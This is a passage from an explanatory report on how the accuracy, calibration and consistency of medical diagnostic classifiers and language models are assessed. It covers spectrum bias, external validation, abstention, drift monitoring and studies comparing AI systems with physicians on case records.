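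Lijmer and colleagues (1999), in *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests*, found a relative diagnostic odds ratio of 3.0 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5) for studies that compared ill patients with a separate control group. At that ratio, a test whose true sensitivity and specificity are both 80% would appear to have about 87% for both. Rutjes and colleagues found a higher ratio of 4.9 for studies of severe cases and healthy controls, but it came from only five studies and had a confidence interval of 0.6 to 37.3. The effect also varies by test. In *Diagnostic accuracy of serological tests for the diagnosis of Chikungunya virus infection*, one type of antibody test had a pooled sensitivity of 93.1% in case-control studies and 83.2% in the others. But in *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* (2026), excluding studies with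 obvious control groups barely changed the results.

Studies that sample ill and healthy people separately go wrong when the healthy people could not plausibly have had the disease, not because of the separate sampling itself. *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* drew both groups from patients doctors had suspected of having a blood clot in the leg, and found much the same accuracy as in the full set of patients. The ratio of only 1.1 that Rutjes and colleagues found for other case-control designs fits this, though it too is imprecise.

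A study without a control group can also end up with easy patients. Pavlou and colleagues compare studies of ultrasound for leg clots. One that recruited every eligible patient in turn found a sensitivity of 70%, while studies that did not reported 100%. Those studies may have left out patients who were hard to scan or whose results were unclear. Published case reports, a common source of test questions for language models, are also selected, but in a different way.

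Case mix matters within a single hospital too. Brann and colleagues' triage model caught 97.5% of sepsis cases in which staff had begun checking for sepsis within half an hour of triage, but only 76% of the others. The overall figure of about 85% is an average of the two, and it would change if the staff became better or worse at spotting sepsis. The 76% figure is the relevant one for a hospital that wants the model to find cases its staff overlook.

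### Accidental cues

A classifier can also be right for a bad reason. In a 2018 study cited by Basar and colleagues, Zech and colleagues tested models for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays from different hospital systems. The models could recognise which hospital system an X-ray came from, and this helped them predict pneumonia because it was much more common in some systems than in others.

Suppose two hospitals each contribute 1,000 X-rays. At the first, 300 of the patients have pneumonia, and at the second only 20 do. A program that gives every X-ray from the first hospital a high score and every X-ray from the second a low one, whatever the lungs look like, has an AUROC of 0.76 on the combined data. Testing it on new X-rays from the same two hospitals gives 0.76 again. Yet its AUROC within either hospital is 0.5, because it can't distinguish patients with pneumonia from those without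 it, and it can't do so at a third hospital either.

This is the main reason for external validation, which tests a model on patients from a source the developers did not use. Internal validation uses patients left out of training but from the same source, so any accidental cue is still there. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* (2025) reports that only a minority of medical AI systems undergo external validation. It cites a review in which most externally validated systems performed worse, and almost 25% of the studies reported a drop of more than 0.10.

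Recent results are mixed. Suleman and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, reviewed six studies and mostly found small losses on outside data. The AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.90 for a chest CT model and from 0.95 to 0.91 for a model that detects prostate cancer on MRI. A multiple sclerosis model reached 0.93 on outside data when its developers added artificially generated images to its training, but only 0.84 when they did not. Guo and colleagues' lung model fell from 0.970 to 0.916 at telling benign from malignant biopsies, which means that the share of malignant-benign pairs it ranked in the wrong order nearly tripled, from 3% to 8.4%.

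Basar and colleagues tested software on 940 patients from four hospitals in Turkey and Bulgaria. Its manufacturer had trained it on more than 300,000 X-rays. For consolidation and other lung opacities, which are often signs of pneumonia, sensitivity ranged from 43% to 86% between hospitals, specificity from 73% to 92%, and positive predictive value from 7% to 72%.

Most of that last range would have occurred even if the software had worked equally well at every hospital. Consolidation or opacity was present in 4.7% of patients at one hospital and 27.8% at another. With the overall sensitivity of 77% and specificity of 82%, those rates alone would give positive predictive values of about 17% and 62%. The rest must come from something else, such as different scanners or patients, or chance. Basar and colleagues could not tell which, and one hospital had only 14 positive cases.

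External validation can also miss flaws in a model. If hospitals everywhere use portable X-ray machines for patients too ill to stand, a model can do well everywhere by recognising the portable machine. And if doctors at the new hospital overlook the same diseases as doctors at the old one, a model trained on the old hospital's diagnoses will pass at the new one too.

### Moving a probability from one clinic to another

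Even a model that uses real signs of disease and was trained on accurate labels will usually overstate the risk where the disease is rarer than in its training data, as in the earlier example of the two clinics. This error is easy to correct if the disease looks the same in both places.

The correction is easiest in odds, which are the probability divided by one minus the probability. By Bayes' rule, for a patient with score s,

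odds of disease given s = [π ÷ (1 − π)] × [P(s | ill) ÷ P(s | healthy)],

where π is the prevalence. The second bracket is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more common the score is among ill patients than among healthy ones. If it is the same in both clinics, it cancels when one divides the odds in the new clinic by the odds in the old one:

new odds = old odds × [π₂ ÷ (1 − π₂)] ÷ [π₁ ÷ (1 − π₁)].

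Suppose a model developed in a clinic where 20% of patients were ill gives a score of 50% to a patient in a new clinic where 2% are ill. The score corresponds to odds of 1. The odds based on prevalence alone are 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25 in the old clinic and 0.02 ÷ 0.98 = 0.0204 in the new one. Adjusting for the new prevalence gives odds of 1 × 0.0204 ÷ 0.25 = 0.082, which is a probability of 0.082 ÷ 1.082, or about 7.5%. With the same adjustment, a score of 90% becomes 42%.

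The correction fails if patients with the disease have milder cases in the new clinic, or if patients without the disease have a different mix of other conditions. Pavlou and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of MRI for ruptured breast implants in which accuracy, presumably measured as a diagnostic odds ratio, was 14 times as high in studies of women with symptoms as in studies of women without. *A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation* also found consistent evidence that measured accuracy changes with disease prevalence and severity.

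The corrected probability can be too high or too low. For a flagged patient in the two-clinic example, the correction turns 69% into 15.5%, which is right if sensitivity and specificity stay at 90%. If milder disease lowers sensitivity in the 2% clinic to 60%, the true figure is 10.9%. If specificity there also rises to 95% because the patients without the disease are healthier, the true figure is 19.7%.

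The correction can also count the same fact twice. Suppose a disease affects 30% of older patients and 1% of younger ones in both clinics, and is rarer in the second clinic only because its patients are mostly young. If the model uses age as a feature, its 30% estimate for an older patient is already right in both clinics, and the correction would wrongly cut it to 3.4%. So before using the formula, a clinic has to know why its prevalence is different. It is safer to follow a few hundred local patients, establish who was ill, and compare the results with the model's probabilities.

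Some software does not allow its calibration to be checked. Basar and colleagues, for example, could not check it because they had only yes-or-no outputs at the manufacturer's threshold.

### What a physician at the bedside could notice

A physician reviewing each case would probably notice a label that comes too late. The clinicians in Weissman and colleagues' survey would already have started antibiotics before the alert arrived. A physician can also see that a patient differs from those in the studies, for example because she has only one lung. The classifier may give no sign of this. *Quality assessment standards in artificial intelligence diagnostic accuracy systematic reviews* warns that such mismatches can produce wrong results with high confidence.

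Physicians would also notice overstated risks fairly quickly. If the software reports a 69% risk and the true risk is 15.5%, a physician who learns the outcomes of ten flagged patients will expect seven to be ill and find one or two. Most physicians would lose patience with the software long before anyone organised a calibration study.

Understated risks are much harder to notice. Suppose the same software moves from the 2% clinic to the 20% clinic. It reports a 0.2% risk for the patients it clears, but the true figure is 2.7%, so two or three of every 100 cleared patients are ill. Nobody has a reason to test them, and some will later go to a different hospital.

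A physician can sometimes catch a model relying on accidental cues. The software that Basar and colleagues tested draws a box around each abnormality it reports, so a radiologist can reject a box in the wrong part of the lung. A probability alone gives the radiologist no location to check. Where pneumonia is common, a model that bases its prediction mainly on which hospital the image came from will be right often enough to seem competent, and only a comparison between hospitals would reveal the problem.

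A physician who reviews a model's output won't catch a mistake in its training labels if he makes the same mistake himself. A doctor who takes delirium for dementia, for example, will agree with a model that learned to do so from other doctors' diagnoses. To find such errors, somebody has to give an independent reference test to a random sample of the patients whom everyone considered healthy. This is slow when the disease is rare. In the 2% clinic, about two of every 1,000 cleared patients would be ill.

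## Reliability: whether the same patient gets the same answer

A classifier is reliable if it gives the same patient the same answer every time, even if that answer is wrong. Suppose two classifiers each diagnose 90 of 100 patients correctly on every run. The first is perfectly reliable because it repeats all its answers, including the same 10 wrong ones. The second gets a different 10 patients wrong each time, so a patient's diagnosis depends partly on when the classifier was run.

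A model can repeat the same wrong answer, and its results on individual questions can vary even when its average score is stable. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) tested small models on 200 medical exam questions, using five prompt styles. On 77 of the questions, Gemma 2 chose the same wrong option all five times. *ClinSeekAgent* (2026) ran a much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, five times on tasks such as predicting a patient's next diagnoses. Its overall score barely changed (a standard deviation of at most 0.4 points), but only 70.5% to 84.5% of individual questions got the same score in all five runs, depending on the benchmark and how the model received the data. A hospital that checked only the average would miss this variation.

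### What can change between two answers

| Property | What differs between the two answers |
|---|---|
| Repeatability | Nothing: same input, same software |
| Stability under rewording or a second image | The description or picture, but not the patient's condition |
| Agreement across devices and sites | The scanner, laboratory or hospital |
| Stability over time | The date, and perhaps the software version |

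A classifier whose internal numbers no longer change always gives the same answer to identical input, but a patient seldom produces identical input twice. If a second scan moves a woman's ADNEX probability from 9.8% to 10.2%, she crosses the usual 10% threshold and gets a different operation. Reliability therefore depends as much on how many patients are close to the threshold as on how precise the measurements are.

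A language model may give different answers to identical input. *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* (Shyr, Ren and colleagues, 2025) explains that the model calculates probabilities for the possible next words and picks one at random in proportion to those probabilities. If "pneumonia" has a probability of 60% and "heart failure" 40% when the model names the diagnosis, two runs will disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4).

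A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks a less likely word, and at zero it always picks the most likely one. Small differences can remain even then, because computers round their sums and the rounding can change with the number of requests a server handles together. *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cites research that traces some of the variation to this rounding, although the paper's own setup gave identical output each time at zero. But a lower temperature doesn't make the model more accurate. In the example, it would answer "pneumonia" every time, including for the patients with heart failure.

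### Asking the same question again

*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three chatbots on patients' questions about respiratory problems, comparing 150 pairs of answers from each. The two answers were clinically consistent in 94.0% of pairs for ChatGPT-5.5, 89.3% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 84.7% for Grok 4.1. Outright contradictions were rare, with one pair for ChatGPT, three for Gemini and five for Grok. Major differences in how urgently the patient should seek care were slightly more common, with eight pairs for Grok.

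Results for older models vary even more. The review *Applications of large language models in tumor boards* cites one study in which only 32% of ChatGPT's responses about breast cancer patients were fully consistent, and another in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 100% consistent on head and neck cancers. The studies used different tasks and may have defined "consistent" differently, so differences between the models may explain only part of the gap.

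Inconsistency has more direct consequences when a model places orders. Bellibatlu and colleagues gave two small language models 50 tasks in a simulated hospital record system and ran each task five times with identical input. At a temperature of 0.7, the larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, placed at least one order in 43 tasks, and its orders differed between runs in all 43. In 26 tasks, it ordered something on some runs and nothing on others. In 28, the orders themselves differed in clinical content, such as the dose or which substance to measure.

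The usual benchmark score would have hidden much of this variation, because all five runs failed in 22 of the 43 tasks and so received the same score. At a temperature of 0.05, the model's orders still differed in 11 of 21 tasks, but never in clinical content. These models passed less than a third of the tasks on average, so the rates are little guide to how software a hospital might buy would perform. The method of comparing the orders themselves is worth copying.

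### The same facts in other words

Subedi (2025), in *The Reliability of LLMs for Medical Diagnosis*, tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and ChatGPT-4o on 52 invented cases. Each case had four versions with superficial changes, and each version ran three times. Neither model changed its diagnosis. When Subedi added supposedly irrelevant details to ten cases, such as a father who collects vinyl records, Gemini changed four diagnoses and ChatGPT changed three.

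Ten cases is a very small test, and each altered case was run only once. But repeating the other cases had never changed a diagnosis, so the added details are more likely than chance to explain the changed diagnoses. Some of those details may have been relevant, though. A physician might well take note if a patient described chest pain as a balloon popping.

In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared five models with ten physicians on triage rather than diagnosis. They changed the patient's gender or the tone of the description, then asked whether the patient could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed a test or referral. On the original cases, GPT-4o agreed with the physicians' majority 91.7% of the time, slightly more than individual physicians did (90.5%). Its accuracy fell by 10.1 points when the patient's language was more colourful.

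Rewriting a case can accidentally change its medical content, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority recommendation had stayed the same. The five models still lost between 1.3 and 14.2 points on average, while the physicians gained 0.8. Selecting cases this way favors the physicians. The models' losses are still a concern, although all five models are now old.

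The order in which a model sees the facts can also change its answer. In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) turned 1,050 published case reports into lists of facts and showed the facts one at a time to nine open-weight models. After each fact, the model could give a diagnosis or wait. Reordering the early facts changed the outcome in 29.0% to 52.9% of cases, depending on the model, including cases where the model switched between giving an answer and giving none.

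Some of this is expected, because a model that answers early has received different facts in each order. But outcomes also differed when the model waited, in both orders, until it had enough evidence to settle the diagnosis. By then it had received the same facts and gave nearly the same probabilities to the ten candidate diagnoses, so the order had changed how it used those probabilities, including whether it answered at all.

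### How often physicians disagree

An inconsistent system might still be more consistent than the physicians it would replace. Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, examined 86,287 first mammograms in the English screening programme. Two readers decided independently whether to recall each woman for more tests.

| | Second reader recalls | Second reader does not |
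|---|---|---|
| First reader recalls | 5,179 | 3,076 |
| First reader does not | 2,466 | 75,566 |

They agreed on 93.6% of the women. But each reader recalled fewer than 10%, so they would have agreed about most women even by deciding at random. At their actual recall rates (9.6% and 8.9%), random decisions would agree on 83.3%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the readers achieved:

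κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.936 − 0.833) ÷ (1 − 0.833) = 0.62.

*How consistent is the interpretation of renal scarring in pediatric patients* lists the usual labels, under which a score from 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" agreement. Agreement looks weaker among the 10,721 women whom at least one reader wanted to recall, since both readers wanted to recall only 48% of them.

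Kappa can mislead when one of the answers is rare. Quinn and colleagues found that readers agreed less often about women who had cancer or developed it by the next screen (89.8%) than about the others (93.6%), yet kappa was higher for the first group (0.79 compared with 0.59). Readers recalled more than half of the women in that group, so chance agreement was much lower than for the others. Quinn and colleagues consider kappa inappropriate for screening. A higher kappa for software than for radiologists means little unless both read the same patients.

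Physicians also disagree with themselves. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites research in which pathologists re-examined biopsies they had diagnosed six months earlier. They repeated their own diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers, 84% of early cancers confined to the milk ducts, and only 53% of benign samples with abnormal cells. In *Dermatological changes in a prospective cohort of acutely ill, hospitalised Malawian children*, three dermatologists graded photographs of skin changes twice. Kappa was 0.47 to 0.58 between each dermatologist's first and second grades, and 0.25 between different dermatologists.

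A fixed classifier would be more consistent than any of these people when shown the same image again. It is unclear whether a language model would be, because these studies used different tasks. Even Gourabathina and colleagues' direct comparison doesn't settle this, because no physician saw more than one version of a case.

Disagreement between readers also helps identify doubtful cases. The two mammogram readers disagreed about 5,542 women, whose cases then went to arbitration. These women included 131 of the 1,279 who had cancer or developed it by the next screen. A fixed classifier run twice on the same image gives the same answer both times, so software that works alone needs another way to identify doubtful cases.

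### Refusing to answer

Some systems abstain, returning no diagnosis when a case is too uncertain. The simplest method uses two thresholds. The system flags patients who score above the upper one, clears those below the lower one, and leaves the rest undecided.

For example, a system might have an error rate of 3% on 700 of 1,000 cases and 15% on the other 300. If it gives no answer for the 300, it makes 21 errors. If its makers force it to answer every case, it makes 66 (21 + 45).

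But the 300 refused patients still need a diagnosis, and they won't get one if nobody takes their cases. If a physician takes them and gets 10% wrong, the total is 51 errors, which is better than the 66 from forcing the software to answer. If the physician gets 20% wrong, the total is 81, which is worse. An error rate that high is quite possible, because cases that are hard for the software may be hard for the physician too.

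A language model could answer each case several times and abstain when its answers differ. This would catch some errors, but not Gemma 2's 77 consistently wrong answers. Shyr and colleagues ran 518 exam cases 100 times each and found that, with four of five prompts, ChatGPT-4 was no more repeatable on cases it got right than on cases it got wrong. But they measured the similarity of whole responses and the model's word probabilities, not whether the final diagnosis stayed the same, so their study doesn't directly test the abstention rule.

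Models can also answer before they have enough information. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, seven of the models Feng and colleagues tested did so in 94.1% to 99.7% of cases. With it off, making the models wait raised accuracy by 29.6 to 48.4 points in the cases they had answered too early. But the researchers knew how long to make them wait because three other models had marked in advance when the evidence became sufficient, and a clinic would not know this.

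### The Canvas Dx autism device

Cognoa's Canvas Dx uses questionnaires and video to help diagnose autism in children aged 18 months to 6 years. *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence-based medical device for diagnosis of autism* (Megerian, Dey and colleagues, 2022) compared its results with specialists' diagnoses in 425 children.

| Device result | Autism | No autism |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 63 | 15 |
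| Negative | 1 | 56 |
| Indeterminate | 58 | 232 |

The published sensitivity of 98.4% (63 of 64) leaves out the 58 autistic children who got no answer. If we include them, about 52% of the autistic children (63 of 122) got a correct positive result.

Megerian and colleagues write that without abstention, sensitivity would fall to 51.6% and specificity to 18.5%. These figures are far too pessimistic because they count every abstention as an error. Tossing a coin for the 290 children who got no answer would give a sensitivity of about 75% and a specificity of about 57%. Megerian and colleagues also report that 91% of these children had a neurodevelopmental condition, but so did 90% of the children who got an answer, so the 91% figure is not evidence that the device abstains on the complicated cases.

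The device gave an answer more often in later studies than in the original trial, where it did so in 32% of cases. It gave an answer for 42 of 80 children (53%) in *Integration of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Autism Diagnostic Device* (Sohl, Linstead and colleagues, 2025) and for 63% of 254 children in a study that *Systematic Review of Autism in Women* summarises. In a specialist clinic, *Integration of an FDA-Authorized Digital Autism Diagnostic Tool* (Resnik, Lane and Turnacioglu, 2026) reported answers for 22 of 28 (79%).

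Autism was much more common in the specialist clinic (68%) than in the trial (29%), and the device gives an answer more often for autistic children. But if it had given answers for autistic and non-autistic children as often as in the trial, the clinic's higher share of autistic children would have raised the overall rate only to about 43%. Chance and other differences between the children may explain some of the remaining increase. Whatever the explanation, a clinic can't use the trial to predict how many children will still need a full assessment.

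In Sohl and colleagues' study, primary care doctors with special training in autism diagnosed the 38 children the device did not. The FDA lists the lack of a result as one of the device's risks because it can delay diagnosis. Withholding a result is a safeguard only where doctors like these are available.

### Noticing when a classifier gets worse

A classifier's accuracy can drift after a hospital starts using it, even if the software stays the same. The hospital may buy a new scanner, or a different kind of patient may start to arrive.

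Sometimes the software also changes. FDA (2025) approved a plan that lets Cognoa retrain Canvas Dx, move its thresholds and add questions without a new application, if it follows the agreed tests. Such updates can improve average accuracy while changing individual answers. If an old yes-or-no classifier is wrong about 30 of 1,000 patients and its replacement is wrong about a different 30, both are 97% accurate, but 60 patients get a different diagnosis. The maker can find such changes by running both versions on the same stored cases.

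To detect drift, a hospital can monitor three things:

- The inputs, such as patients' ages, the share of missing test results or the brightness of images.
- The outputs, such as the share of patients the software flags or refuses.
- The errors, by comparing outputs with diagnoses established in some other way.

The first two are quick to monitor, but they can show only that something has changed, not that accuracy has fallen. For instance, a change in prevalence alters the share of patients flagged and can worsen calibration even when the software has no fault. Only the third measures accuracy, and it requires reliable diagnoses.

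The clinic where 2% of 10,000 patients are ill shows why this is hard. Its classifier starts with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The table compares a serious fault, in which sensitivity drops to 70%, with a harmless change, in which the disease becomes slightly rarer.

| | At the start | Sensitivity falls to 70% | Prevalence falls to 1.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 1,160 | 1,120 | 1,128 |
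| Flagged patients who are ill | 180 (15.5%) | 140 (12.5%) | 144 (12.8%) |
| Ill patients cleared | 20 | 60 | 16 |

If the clinic follows up only flagged patients, it will see almost the same numbers in both cases, even though the fault has tripled the number of missed patients.

If a clinician also diagnoses every patient, some of the 40 extra missed cases will appear as disagreements with the software. The comparison is reliable only if the clinician records a diagnosis before seeing the output. In Sohl and colleagues' study, all 42 of the device's answers matched the clinicians' final diagnoses, but the clinicians had seen those answers first. Such agreement could stay high even if the device deteriorated.

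Without a clinician, the clinic has to rely on reference tests in a random sample of cleared patients. The fault would raise the expected number of ill patients in a sample of 1,000 from about two to seven. Chance variation can easily obscure a difference that small, so the clinic might need several samples to be confident that something was wrong.

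## What it shows when AI outperforms physicians on case records

Since 2024, several research teams have given the same cases to AI systems and to physicians, and the AI systems have usually diagnosed more of them correctly. These results seem to support a simple argument for letting software diagnose on its own:

1. The system diagnoses a set of cases more accurately than physicians do.
2. The comparison is fair to the physicians.
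3. The cases are like those the system would meet in practice.
4. Therefore the system can decide alone.

The evidence for the first premise is strong. The other two, fairness and realism, are much harder to establish. Even if all three hold, a system could still be unsafe to use without a physician judging the case.

### The main comparisons

In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's o1 models in six experiments. Five used published or specially written cases. The sixth used the records of 76 randomly selected patients from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The model and two senior physicians each read the record as it stood at three points in the visit and listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other physicians graded the lists without knowing who had written them.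 When asked to guess, they nearly always answered "can't tell".

Microsoft's MAI-DxO chooses its own questions and diagnostic tests. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) covers the version that *Science* published in October 2026. The main evaluation used 304 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes for teaching, and a second used emergency admissions.

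Ferber and colleagues (2026, *Nature*) tested MIRA, the system that works inside a simulated hospital record. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a comment in *Nature Medicine*, summarises the design. MIRA worked through 574 emergency cases covering eight diagnoses, and ten physicians worked through 311 of those cases. MIRA and the physicians had the same eleven tools and more than 85,000 possible actions, according to EKFZ for Digital Health's *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records*.

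The fourth system, Doctorina, interviews patients by text. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026) compared it with eight physicians on 150 invented primary care cases in Polish. Most of these researchers work for the company that makes Doctorina.

The table gives the results. Those for MAI-DxO come from a Korean news report, 박 (2026), *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*.

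| System | Cases | AI correct | Physicians correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 76 emergency patients, at triage | 67.1% | 55.3% and 50.0% |
| MAI-DxO | 304 published teaching cases | 83% | 22% without references, 36% with them |
| MAI-DxO | Emergency admissions | 80% | 47% |
| MIRA | 311 emergency cases | 87.8% | 78.1% |
| Doctorina | 150 invented primary care cases | 82.0% | 57.0% |

The rows are not comparable with each other. For o1, "correct" means that the right diagnosis, or one very close to it, was somewhere in the list of five. For Doctorina and the physicians compared with it, the right diagnosis had to come first.

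A model might do well on published cases because it read them during training. Brodeur and colleagues checked for this by comparing o1-preview's accuracy on cases published before and after its training data ended. It listed the correct diagnosis in 79.8% of the earlier cases and 73.5% of the later ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Memory is also unlikely to explain the emergency results, since those records were private.

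The advantage also does not depend on specialised software. Nkansah and colleagues also gave four general-purpose models the instruction "Pretend you're a doctor and consult a patient". The models put the correct diagnosis first in 66.7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) to 78.7% (Kimi K3) of cases, compared with 57.0% for the physicians. o1 dates from 2024, so its results probably understate what current models can do.

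### Choosing tests within a budget

A system that receives the whole record never has to decide what to find out. MAI-DxO does, and Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, explain how an earlier version went about it. Each case opens with two or three sentences about the patient. The system then repeats the following steps:

1. A language model plays five doctors. The first keeps a list of the three likeliest diagnoses, with a probability for each. The second proposes up to three tests that would best tell them apart. The third argues against the leading diagnosis, the fourth opposes expensive tests that would reveal little, and the fifth checks the panel's work for errors.
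2. The panel agrees to ask questions, order tests or, if it is certain enough, give a final diagnosis.
3. Before it orders tests, a budget tracker can estimate what the case has cost so far and what each test would add, so that the panel can reconsider.
4. A second language model, the gatekeeper, holds the full case file and reveals only what the panel asked for.

Each round of questions costs $300, the price of a visit, and test prices come from a US health system's 2023 price list. Without prices, a system could order every test, and its accuracy would show little about its judgement. According to 박, MAI-DxO's estimated costs in the *Science* version were a third to a half of those of existing systems.

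### Physicians without books or colleagues

The physicians in these studies often worked under worse conditions than they would in a clinic. Those in Nkansah and colleagues' study had no reference material. Each interviewed 30 simulated patients by text in a single session of about six hours, which left about 12 minutes per case to type questions, a diagnosis, tests and treatment. Three of the eight physicians were still in training. The reviewers could also see which answers came from Doctorina.

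Many of the physicians' errors were diagnoses that the case authors had listed as acceptable alternatives. If these alternatives count as correct, the physicians score 85.0% and Doctorina 97.3%, which cuts the gap from 25 percentage points to 12.

In the MAI-DxO results, physicians with textbooks and internet search scored 36%, compared with 22% for those without. If the two groups were otherwise similar, references closed 14 of the 61 points between the unaided physicians and the system. The remaining 47-point gap is very large, but these were general physicians, and 박 cites an objection from TechCrunch that specialists or teams handle cases this hard in real hospitals. Likewise, the physicians compared with MIRA on emergency cases included radiologists and specialists in blood cancers.

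Whether such comparisons are fair depends on who would otherwise make the diagnosis. Comparing the AI with a general physician who has internet access is reasonable for patients who would only see a general physician. For patients in a large hospital, the AI should be compared with the hospital team, which none of these studies did.

Even with more books and colleagues, the physicians in these studies would have had no chance to use private information, such as how ill somebody looked, because they read a record or typed questions to a simulated patient. Their scores show how well physicians interpret recorded data, not how well a physician at the bedside would have done. The older comparisons by Grove and colleagues already gave good reason to expect physicians to lose when interpreting recorded data.

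The Boston study could have come closer to answering this. Other physicians had examined those 76 patients and recorded what they thought was wrong, but Brodeur and colleagues did not score their opinions against the model's.

### What a written case has already settled

Before a case record exists, a clinician has to decide what to ask, examine and record. Even the short case openings in MAI-DxO's test reflect such decisions. One describes a man in a hospital in Argentina with fever and respiratory failure, whose scans showed shadows on the lungs and whose haematocrit (the share of the blood made up of red cells) was 56.9%. The writer chose to include the country and that one blood result out of many. The physicians received the same hints, so the comparison may still be fair, but the task was easier than diagnosing the patient in person.

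Emergency records contain more of these decisions as the visit goes on. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the Boston paper, lists what the records contained at three stages. At triage, they had a nurse's note, an urgency rating and a presumptive diagnosis. The second stage added the emergency physician's findings and reasoning, and the third added the admitting team's assessment and plan.

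| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency physician's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

Between triage and admission, o1's lead over the better physician shrinks from nine patients to two. By admission, o1 and both physicians were reading the conclusions of doctors who had examined the patient, so o1's 81.6% is partly those doctors' work. The triage figure is better evidence of what a model could do without them, although it still depends on a nurse.

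Doctors had also judged all 76 patients ill enough to admit, so the sample could not include anyone a doctor had wrongly sent home.

Published teaching cases are selected even more heavily, because they are unusual and have a known answer. This selection can reverse the ranking of a system and a physician. Suppose that of 1,000 patients with a cough, 10 have a rare disease. A system recognises all 10 but also wrongly diagnoses the rare disease in a tenth of the others. A physician diagnoses a common illness every time. On a test made up of the 10 rare cases, the system scores 100% and the physician 0%. In the clinic, the system diagnoses 901 patients correctly and the physician 990. The physician's 10 errors may still be worse than the system's 99, but the test cannot detect the 99 because it leaves out the patients without the rare disease.

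Nkansah and colleagues avoided this problem by basing their cases on the most common diagnoses in Polish health service data, but they left out codes that record only a symptom. The test therefore excluded, for example, patients whose tiredness is never explained, and it did not penalize a system for always naming a disease.

### Systems that choose their own tests

If AI's accuracy on case records depended mostly on clinicians' choice of examinations, a system that had to choose its own should perform much worse. *Emulating Clinician Cognition via Self-Evolving Deep Clinical Research* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, DxEvolve, that requested examinations one at a time for 80 patients with acute abdominal pain and diagnosed 90.4% correctly. Clinicians in an earlier study had scored 88.8% with all the results in front of them. The difference is about one patient, so this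 is a tie, but the system had less information.

But an old record contains results only for tests that somebody ordered at the time. Nori and colleagues noticed that when their gatekeeper answered "Not Available" to a request, the system could infer that the real doctors had not thought the test worth doing, and therefore that it was on the wrong track.

To avoid this, the gatekeeper makes up plausible results. That removes the hint but may create another, because the gatekeeper has access to the final diagnosis and writes results to fit the case, while real test results are sometimes misleading. Physicians who reviewed 508 of its responses found problems with only eight, and none gave away the diagnosis. Obvious leaks therefore seem rare, although reviewers would find it harder to notice results that fit the case too well.

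Simulated patients have a similar weakness. MIRA's patients drew their answers from discharge summaries, which doctors write at the end of a stay. A doctor who already knows the patient had appendicitis is more likely to record that the pain began near the navel and moved to the right. Doctorina's simulated patient answered truthfully from a list of facts that clinicians had prepared around a chosen diagnosis, whereas real patients forget things and some play down their symptoms.

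### When members of the public supply the history

In a randomised trial with 1,298 members of the public, Bean and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI models identify medical conditions when a person, rather than a written case, supplies the information. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. When three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) received the medical scenarios directly, they identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of them. People using the same models identified one in fewer than 34.5% of cases and did no better than a control group without AI.

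This is strong evidence that a high score on written cases does not carry over to use by the public, but weaker evidence about why. Part of the loss came from facts that users left out and the models did not ask about. But the models also often mentioned the right condition during the conversation, and it did not make it into the final answer. A system that gave its own diagnosis would avoid this second loss, so the fall from 94.9% probably overstates the harm from incomplete histories alone.

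A better interview can also recover some of the missing facts. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a randomised study of 13,917 people by Breda and colleagues (2026), in which AI agents that worked through a systematic symptom interview before offering an opinion did better than agents that let the user lead. The interviewing agents' lists of possible diagnoses were also more accurate than those of clinicians who read the same conversations, although the clinicians could not ask their own questions.

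Prompting a model to gather more history can lower its accuracy, by up to 11.3% in an earlier study that Sivanathan and colleagues cite. A system also has to detect when it still has too little information. For example, a woman with a headache may not mention that it became severe within seconds, which can be a sign of bleeding around the brain, but a doctor would ask how quickly it came on.

In a test with 1,000 simulated headache consultations, models seldom detected missing information. They classified 5.2% of cases as not yet decidable when given a complete history, and only 13.8% when given a fifth of the information. The range of diagnoses they gave did not widen with less information.

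### Whether the tests leave out the dangerous patients

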